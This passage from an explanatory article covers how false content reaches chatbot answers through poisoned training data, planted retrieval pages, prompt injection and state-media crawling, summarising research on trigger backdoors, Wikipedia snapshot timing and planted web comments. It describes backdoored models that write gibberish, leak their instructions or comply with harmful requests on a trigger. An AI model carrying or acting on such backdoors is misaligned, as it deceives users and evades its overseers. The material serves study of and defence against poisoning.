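# Where poisoned content enters a language model's answers: trained weights and retrieved text

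## What a model has learned and what it looks up

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot is a product built around one. When someone asks a chatbot a factual question, the content of the answer can come from the model itself, which can state many facts because it was trained on an enormous body of text, from pages or documents that the system fetches in response to the question and adds to the model's input, or from both. Someone who wants the chatbot to repeat a falsehood can publish false documents in the hope that a developer will collect them for training, or put up a page that a search engine may return tomorrow, and the resulting false sentence looks much the same to the user in either case.

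### How training leaves facts in the weights

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that together determine which text it produces. A small model has hundreds of millions of them, and a large one has far more. To set the weights during training, the developer's software runs the model over text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text would get a slightly higher probability. Training therefore minimises the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the training text. "Lima" follows "The capital of Peru is" in many documents, and each occurrence shifts the weights in the same direction, until the model gives "Lima" nearly all of the probability.

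This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and the weights don't record where a fact came from. The effect of the Peru sentence is spread across numbers that also encode many other facts, so a developer cannot simply find the sentence in the model and delete it. The model's knowledge also stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training on selected examples, which makes the same kind of small adjustments to the weights.

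### Two memories

The usual names for the two places come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They took BART, a text generator with 400 million weights, and attached a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million 100-word passages. They called BART's weights, or parameters, the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. They called the whole method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name that now covers almost any system that gives a model retrieved text along with the question.

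Their system computes the probability of an answer like this:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one passage from the index. p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever, the component that searches the index, gives to passage z for this question. The retriever turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then multiplies the question's list by each passage's list entry by entry and adds up the products. A larger total means a higher p(z|x). p(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator produces answer y when it reads the question together with that passage. The sum is defined over every passage in the index, but in practice it includes only the k highest-ranked ones, the top-k, with k set to 5 or 10 during training. A passage that ranks just below the cutoff contributes nothing.

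Suppose the retriever returns an honest passage with probability 0.7 and a planted, false one with probability 0.3. The generator gives the false answer with probability 0.1 when it receives the honest passage and 0.9 when it receives the planted one. By the formula, the overall probability of the false answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. To raise it, an attacker has to make the planted passage rank higher or make the generator more likely to give the false answer after receiving that passage.

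Lewis and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two memories. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each post, once with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and once with one from 2018. With the matching index, the model named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The weights were the same throughout, so the answers mostly followed the index. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage and described the index as "human-writable", meaning that anyone who can edit it can update the system without retraining. An attacker who can edit the index can change the system's answers in the same way.

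The system still relied on its weights when the index was available, though. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it got 11.8% of answers right in cases where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. When it generated a clue about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the first word of a book title but had almost no influence on the rest, because the weights were enough to finish "The Sun Also Rises". A single sentence can therefore draw on both the weights and the retrieved text, which makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

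### One answer from a search-connected chatbot

Today's chatbots keep the two memories but connect them differently. The 2020 system retrieved text for every question, used the question itself as the query, and searched a frozen copy of one encyclopedia. A current chatbot may answer without searching. When it does search, it writes its own queries and usually sends them to a search engine that covers the open web. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells.

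The model first has to produce either a search request or the opening of an answer. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, recent events, current prices and possibly outdated details about people or companies call for a search, while settled facts, mathematics and creative writing do not. The CCR8 question clearly calls for a search. Many questions are less clear, and products differ widely in how they handle them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

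Part of the difference comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's message. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, it ran a search on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of o4-mini's tendency to search seems to come from the model itself.

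ChatGPT then writes its own search queries. In OpenAI's example, it turns the researcher's question into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, into "CHS-114 conference 2025", which contains a name the researcher never typed. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser for 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They ran each question 20 times in the two settings they studied most fully, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Neither setting searched for the user's exact words in any run where the queries were visible. GPT-5.5 Instant used only English queries in 69.6% of the runs that began with a Chinese question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting, averaged almost 12 queries over about three rounds of searching. If an attacker writes a page to match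 a user's question word for word, the page may therefore not match the queries ChatGPT sends.

A search engine, often run by another company, then ranks pages against the query. ChatGPT sometimes passes its queries to outside providers, and Microsoft says Copilot writes a short query for Bing. The engine returns only a small number of results. In chat logs donated by 613 users, Amani and colleagues counted about 14 results per query for ChatGPT, 9 each for Claude and Grok, and 5 for DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but did not appear in Claude's. A post planted on Reddit could therefore reach some chatbots and not others.

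The results, or extracts from them, go into the model's context window, the text available to it while it writes. Sometimes they are filtered first, as in newer versions of Anthropic's tool, where the model writes a small program to discard irrelevant material. The model receives what remains and the question as one long input. The passages have no visible weights like the p(z|x) in the explicit sum of 2020, so an outsider can see which pages came back but not how much each one influenced the answer.

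Finally, the model composes the answer and attaches citations. In the traces that Jiang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 Instant had about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited six or seven. Uncited pages can also affect the answer, as Amani and colleagues found when they split answers into single claims and looked for support for each. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and set-up, had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any page, cited or not, and presumably came from the weights. A false claim in a searched answer may therefore come from a cited page, an uncited page or no page. The unsupported claims were also the least accurate, with an average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5, against 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Other language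 models did the scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### Four different ways to go wrong

Writers use the word "poisoning" for things that have little in common beyond the bad result. Training-data poisoning places content in the data from which a model learns, so that the model behaves or answers as the attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase as poisoning, and separate attacks that alter only the data from attacks that also tamper with the training procedure. Most of the attacks they reviewed use a trigger. The attacker adds a string such as "cf" to certain training examples along with a bad output, and the trained model then behaves normally until "cf" appears in its input. This hidden, trigger-dependent behaviour is called a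 backdoor. A false claim about a politician or a medicine needs no trigger, since the attacker wants it to appear whenever anyone asks about the subject.

Retrieval poisoning does not change the model's weights. The attacker puts a document where a retriever or search engine will fetch it, as in the PoisonedRAG attack, and the model repeats its content. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby. The planted passage states that older cast lists name Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected the error and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant. The passage contains no command. The attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the passage and the model's answer then adopts its claim, which Lu and colleagues treat as separate requirements.

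The Willoughby passage would not count as poisoning under Fendley and colleagues' definition, because it plays no part in training. In the retrieval literature, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out attacks confined to a model's parameters. Both literatures use the word "poisoning" often, but someone who reads only one of them will learn about only part of the problem.

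Prompt injection also arrives in fetched text, but the text contains instructions to the model, such as to ignore the other sources, recommend a product or send the user to a particular address. The distinction from retrieval poisoning matters for defence, because a filter that looks for commands would not catch a poisoned paragraph about studio contracts that contains none. In practice the two categories overlap. Xu and colleagues sort 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first acts, and put 42 under poisoning of the stored documents and one under exploitation of text already retrieved. Several of the 42 involve planting documents that contain commands, so sorting by whether the text contains commands would give prompt injection a larger share.

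Language models also make errors without any attacker's involvement. A model can invent a fluent falsehood (a hallucination), repeat something that was true before its knowledge cutoff but no longer is, misread a correct page, or accurately report a page whose author made a mistake. The 2020 system named the wrong leaders when it was given Wikipedia from the wrong year, though nobody had planted false text. Readers can rarely tell from a false answer alone whether someone caused it deliberately, and any estimate of what attackers achieve has to subtract the errors that would have happened anyway.

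### An accounting formula for a false answer

A short formula keeps these contributions apart. Let P be the probability that a chatbot gives a false answer to some particular question:

P = (1 − s)·w + s·[r·a + (1 − r)·w′]

The system searches with probability s. If it doesn't search, the answer comes from the weights and is false with probability w. If it does, it fetches a planted page with probability r, and then adopts the planted claim with probability a. If it fetches no planted page, the answer is false with probability w′, which covers both honest mistakes on the fetched pages and the model's own mistakes. Retrieval poisoning works through r and a. Training-data poisoning raises w, and perhaps w′. Ordinary error is what w and w′ would be without an attacker. Prompt injection fits if a also counts cases in which the model follows a planted instruction and answers falsely as a result.

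The values in the following table are invented, and only the arithmetic is meant seriously.

| Invented case | s | r | a | w | w′ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure question, planted page | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 25.2% |
| Well-covered question, planted page | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| Obscure question, planted page, few searches | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.1% |
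| False claim in the weights, no planted page | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.02 | 11.6% |
| False claim in the weights, few searches | 0.14 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.02 | 43.3% |

For the obscure question the sum is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 25%. Without the planted page it would be 2%. On the well-covered question the same attacker gains only about a third of a percentage point, because r and a are both small and are multiplied together. They probably tend to be small or large together, since a planted page on a topic with few reliable pages (a data void) has little competition in the ranking and little to contradict it in the context window.

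Searching more often makes a chatbot more exposed to planted pages and less exposed to false claims in its weights. At 0.14, the share of prompts on which GPT-5.3-chat searched in the test by Amani and colleagues, a chatbot largely avoids the planted page but is badly exposed to a false claim in its weights. Neither 0.14 nor Claude's 0.83 is a fixed property of a product, however. In the donated chats, which span a period of steadily rising search use, only about 6% of ChatGPT turns and under 3% of Claude turns involved a search, since most of what people type into a chatbot is not a request for current facts. The s in the formula should therefore be the chance that the chatbot searches on the question at hand.

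The chance r also has to be a probability, because the same question does not retrieve the same pages each time. Jiang and colleagues report that, of the pages GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved in 20 runs of a question, 44.5% appeared in only one run and 7.7% in at least 14. A planted page can therefore mislead one user and not be retrieved for the next, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that other users won't be misled.

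The formula simplifies in a few places. It counts a planted page as harmless if the model reads and rejects it, although the answer could still be wrong for some other reason. In the obscure case, including those other errors would add at most about 0.3 points if their rate stayed at 2%. The two rows on poisoned weights hold w′ at 0.02, as though a search erased whatever the model had learned. This favors searching, since many claims in searched answers have no support in any fetched page. The formula also describes a single moment, but fetched text can later become training material. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that does this on purpose. A model reads retrieved evidence, and a copy without the evidence learns to match its predictions through an added memory module, so that later answers need no search. If one of the retrieved pages were false, its claim could presumably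 pass into the module too, and taking the page down afterwards would not remove it.

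## How false documents in training data change what a model says

In the formula for a false answer, w is the chance that a chatbot answers falsely from its weights alone. An attacker who wants to raise w usually can't change the weights directly, so they can only publish text and wait for it to be used in training. A crawler must collect the page, a program must extract its text, and the text must pass several filters. Even then, the page is only one document among millions or billions in the training run.

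### Getting text into a dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data and examined the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an outsider could do so. Their attacks exploit the delay between when someone checks a page and when someone copies it.

Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures from those addresses. Domain registrations lapse, so anyone could buy an abandoned domain and serve different pictures to everyone who later downloaded the set. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned only error messages, and logged over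 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks and found none.

Many language models learn from Wikipedia, using the complete copies it publishes twice a month. The program that made these copies went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict, mostly to within half an hour, when it would reach a given article, and make a false edit just before. Editors often repair vandalism within minutes, but by then the false text would already be in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They did not edit any articles themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these figures.

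Expired domains have since become less useful to attackers. Six datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the image does, so that downloaders can discard images that no longer match. This also discards many harmless images. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, because websites often resize and re-encode images. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying the release of each copy by a day so that it could include editors' corrections.

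The larger change since 2023 is that researchers now worry more about ordinary web pages than about Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. Carlini and colleagues had already pointed out that Common Crawl is harder to protect, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who reverts bad changes. An attacker there doesn't need precise timing, only text on ordinary websites, many of which accept comments from strangers.

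### What the filters remove

Graf and colleagues traced planted comments through the whole process without posting anything on a real site. They took pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025, replaced the genuine comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends in the training data is a product of three probabilities:

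P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

With their measurements this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The site's owner can prevent the attack. The 3.4% overstates how many pages an attacker could use, because it counts every page with a detectable comment section. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 let people post without an account, and stored pages don't show whether the server filters spam. The site must also let the crawler in, and the text must be on the page when the crawler visits. Common Crawl stores pages as the server sends them, before any scripts run, so it misses most adverts, which load by script. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots.

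Extraction software then strips out menus and other clutter, and loses 28% of the planted comments. Three filters remove most of the remaining pages. About 29% pass rules on length, repetition, odd symbols and blocked addresses. Of those, 40% pass as English, and 47% of the English pages score high enough on a quality classifier. None of these programs checks whether a claim is true, and a planted comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter easily. Overall, 7.2% of pages with genuine comments passed all three filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so most of the losses had nothing to do with the falsehoods.

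Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference either, presumably because each comment sat on a page that was otherwise unique. It would probably remove most copies of an identical article posted on a hundred sites. An attacker with their own site doesn't need to find a comment box, but a developer can exclude the whole site with one blocklist entry.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, false or slanted claims survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters, which typical backdoors use, survived in 1.2%.

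At a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages. By the same figures, they would have to try about 6,300 if they targeted only pages with comment sections. Both estimates are based on one open pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. Still, automated commenting software could make that many attempts.

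### 250 documents at every size

A false document in the corpus shifts the weights only slightly, and the updates from other documents may strengthen that shift, leave it unchanged or undo it. False content has to be repeated to have a lasting effect, and until recently researchers measured the repetition as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. If the effect depends on the share, large models are fairly safe, because hardly anyone could plant that much text.

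Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

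Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

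The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model learned the backdoor just as well, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training across the sizes, after the models had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

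Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than their share of the training data. Packing many of them into one batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update) made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs enough separate updates to learn the behavior. In fine-tuning experiments, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

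These results are strong evidence against measuring the poisoning threat as a percentage of the training data, at least for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tried. They don't show that anyone could carry out such an attack on a finished chatbot. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, and they didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

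### Would 250 documents plant a false fact?

It is tempting to conclude that 250 false web pages could make a model of any size repeat a lie. But the experiments planted triggers, and a false fact works without one, a case that Fendley and colleagues call an "identity trigger". For the number to carry over, all of the following would have to be true:

- Clean documents only dilute the planted ones and don't counteract them.
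- A false claim takes no more repetition to learn than gibberish after a trigger.
- Documents with false claims reach the training data at least as easily.
- The false claim is still there after the model has become a chatbot.

**Clean documents and competition.** Suppose the training data complete some phrase truthfully n_T times and falsely n_F times, and the model gives the false completion probability p. These sentences contribute −n_F log p − n_T log(1 − p) to the quantity that training minimises, and the minimum lies at

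p = n_F / (n_F + n_T)

No clean document contains a backdoor's trigger, so n_T is zero and the best p is 1, however much unrelated text the corpus contains. The 250 documents only have to be enough for the model to learn the pattern. For a false fact, n_T is the number of true statements, which normally grows with the corpus. Against 1,000 true statements, 250 false ones give p = 20%. In a corpus ten times as large, with 10,000 true statements, the same 250 give 2.4%. The formula is crude, since a model also generalises across wordings and the order of training matters, but it shows why a constant number of documents shouldn't be expected to overturn a well-documented fact. If nobody else has written about the subject, n_T is close to zero and p is close to 1, much as it is for a backdoor.

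The best data on this competition come from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued training existing models on simple sentences about capital cities. For the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they kept 465 true statements about each of 11 countries and added false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The false capital scored higher than the true one in 54.5% of direct tests with 500 false statements per country (52% of the total), and in all of them with 1,000 (68%). The answers therefore flipped at about the point where false statements began to outnumber true ones.

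This agreement with the formula is partly luck. The models had already seen the true capitals many times in their original training, which should have affected the result. False sentences also made up about 21% of the added text at the lower dose and 35% at the higher, far more than an outsider could get into a web crawl. Still, another of their experiments shows the role of competition. When Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on false statements without true ones about the same countries, 128 repetitions per country were enough to flip all 12 capitals. The training settings also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is in the expected direction.

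Graf and colleagues tested how much poisoned text it takes to shift a model's preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on text containing planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, a little more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. The share of held-out comparisons in which it favoured the planted name rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. With a hundred times as much poison, the share reached only 71.5%. The effect was much weaker than the collapse into gibberish, even though the unpoisoned model had almost no preference to overturn.

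The attack looks harder when measured in documents than in tokens. If a planted comment is about 50 tokens long, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try more than 7 million randomly chosen pages.

A planted false fact also has to meet a harder requirement than a backdoor, because users ask about a subject in many different words. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues checked that similar-looking phrases did not set off the backdoor, and they counted this precision as a success. A planted fact that depended on such exact wording would be a failure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

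A false fact is more likely than a backdoor to reach the training data. Quality filters and rewriting typically remove text like the backdoor's 400 random tokens, but not a fluent false paragraph. An attacker who wants a backdoor may therefore have to publish many more than 250 documents to get 250 into the data.

**Surviving later training.** After fine-tuning, developers often add a round of training that raises the probability of answers people preferred. Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison from the main training run survives both stages. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and planted false comparisons, such as that HP printers are better than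 Epson's or that California is larger than Texas.

The gibberish, leaked instructions and false comparisons persisted, but compliance with harmful requests did not. After both rounds of later training, the 7-billion-parameter model still stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for the two states. The gibberish attack also persisted when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

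A planted fact can therefore outlast the training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used, and by "persist" Zhang and colleagues meant any measurable effect. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the effect that remained after fine-tuning was measurable but mostly small. At the 0.1% dose, fine-tuning reduced the planted preference in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19 points above the clean model to 2.6. In the 65-million-parameter model it fell from 18.6 to 7.4, so the larger model kept less. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose, without question and answer labels, nothing remained in the largest model. The models they tested are small by current standards, so it is unknown whether this decline continues in models a hundred times larger.

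It thus seems plausible that a near-constant number of false documents can change what a model says about claims that no other document contradicts, but implausible for facts that the web states repeatedly. Settling this would require an experiment that keeps the number of false documents fixed while the number of true ones grows with the corpus, which none of these experiments did. Audits of Common Crawl can help answer the separate question of how often false claims already outnumber true ones in real training data.

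### How far a planted fact spreads

Someone may ask a model about a fact directly, or ask for a summary or recommendation that depends on it. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can fail every direct question about a fact and still mostly act on the truth.

They tested this with a guessing game. The board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one from training. The model, which doesn't see the whole board, answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule never changes, so the choice can differ only if the answers do. The training text contained no examples of the game. Each poisoned model had a control that received the same amount of training, but on true statements.

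The table gives the results for all eight models, in percent, after 1,000 added statements per country.

| Model | False capital preferred, direct test | False card chosen: true training → false training | Correct card chosen: true training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
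| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

In direct tests, models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but in the game their choices of the false card rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the game's rule, which corrects any single wrong answer, so the false card is chosen only if several answers point to it. But the gap exists even before the rule applies. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models with truthful training. The gap is probably mostly because the direct tests resemble the training sentences much more than the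 game's questions do.

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the false capital's card account for only 10.3 of those points. The other errors were choices of cards that nobody had planted. When some of the answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match can be a third city, and someone looking only at the final choice would see no connection with the training on false documents.

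The wording of a request can also affect whether a model uses the false fact. When asked for the currency used in Chile's capital, a poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Only four prompts from one trained model met the strict checks that Tian and Rizoiu set for this test. In the wider set of 231 questions, answers were based on the false city 63 times when the prompt asked for the capital first, and once when it asked for the answer alone.

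A correct direct answer doesn't rule out damage either. At a dose of 500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered the direct test correctly for 15 of 33 capitals. Those 15 accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which the model switched from the correct capital to the false one. Training had made the false capital more probable, but not quite enough to overtake the correct one on the direct test.

Tian and Rizoiu tested real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested over 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text in which 100 passages, or 1.76% of the total, were based on these posts. When they asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15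 of its 36 answers claimed there had been arson arrests. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183, so a fact-checker searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which led the model to repeat the arrest claim. Passages that mentioned arson arrests but gave the correct number, 24, still produced the claim in 58% of answers. Passages with the false number but the correct legal wording never did. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs.

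False medical claims could hurt people, so the text a model generates matters more in medicine than how it ranks two candidate answers. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues compared poisoned models with matched unpoisoned ones and, as Tian and Rizoiu note, used blinded clinical review to judge whether the generated passages were harmful. This is a more demanding test than comparing the probabilities of two prepared sentences, as Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. As with other subjects, though, the dose of false documents needed to change a model's answers depends on how many accurate documents compete with them. Many accurate pages contradict a falsehood about a common drug, but few may contradict one about a rare disease.

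### Training on the truth afterwards

Later training can undo the effect of false documents, but it doesn't always. Tian and Rizoiu first tried to remove false facts about capitals by continuing training on text that left out the affected countries. On 165 prompts to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146. The German backdoor in Pythia had faded under clean training, but here nothing in the new text contradicted the false fact.

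Training on the true statements restored the models' direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the false statements had been introduced. In one experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed an ordinary check. In the game, they picked the right card on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. The poisoned models' yes-or-no answers had become nearly useless, but not because the models still favored the false capital, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards.

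In another experiment, the training data contained the false statements alongside the true ones. Correction brought the direct preference for the true capital back to 98.8%, but game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some results were higher than those of clean models and others were lower. All these experiments used a single small model with three runs each, so the near-total collapse may be peculiar to that set-up. The milder case is also closer to what an attacker on the open web can do, since they can add false pages to a crawl but can seldom remove the true ones.

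## State media in training data

A government that controls its country's media can add false statements to a crawl and keep true ones out, because it decides what newspapers print. It can do this without attacking a model or knowing that one exists. Crawlers collect published text, developers train models on it, and a chatbot's answers in the country's language may drift towards the government's view. In the formula p = n_F / (n_F + n_T), state publishing can raise n_F and censorship can lower n_T, although much of what state media publish is slanted rather than false.

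The main evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, who published the six connected studies of *State media control influences large language models* in *Nature* in May 2026. To show that state media changed a chatbot's answers, researchers have to establish four links:

1. A crawler stored the text.
2. A developer kept it in a training set.
3. The trained model memorised at least some of it.
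4. The model answers questions differently because of it.

Text can drop out at steps between publication and a model's answers, so evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. Memorisation may not be a necessary step, since text that a model can't recite may still shift its answers. It is useful mainly as evidence of what was in the training data, which most AI companies keep secret. If a model can complete a distinctive passage, that passage was probably in its training data.

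### In the crawl

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. Its English-language site has been growing since 2023. The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched the Common Crawl archive for that site's pages. The archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, April 2026).

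The site has two files that make it easy to crawl: a sitemap, which lists its pages, and a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. The American Sunlight Project, which has investigated the network, calls the network's tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing content in bulk so that models absorb or retrieve it. But the two files are weak evidence of that aim, because ordinary websites also use them to attract search engines.

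A Common Crawl release has about 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of one. That many pages is also 160 times as many as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor. But how much they could change a model's answers depends on how many other pages cover the same subjects.

Other propaganda pages are archived without their article text. Google's threat researchers described Glassbridge in 2024 as a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under new names. Common Crawl has stored many of the network's pages, but the articles load by script, so the crawler misses them. DFRLab checked several of the stored pages and found no article text in any of them.

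### In the training set

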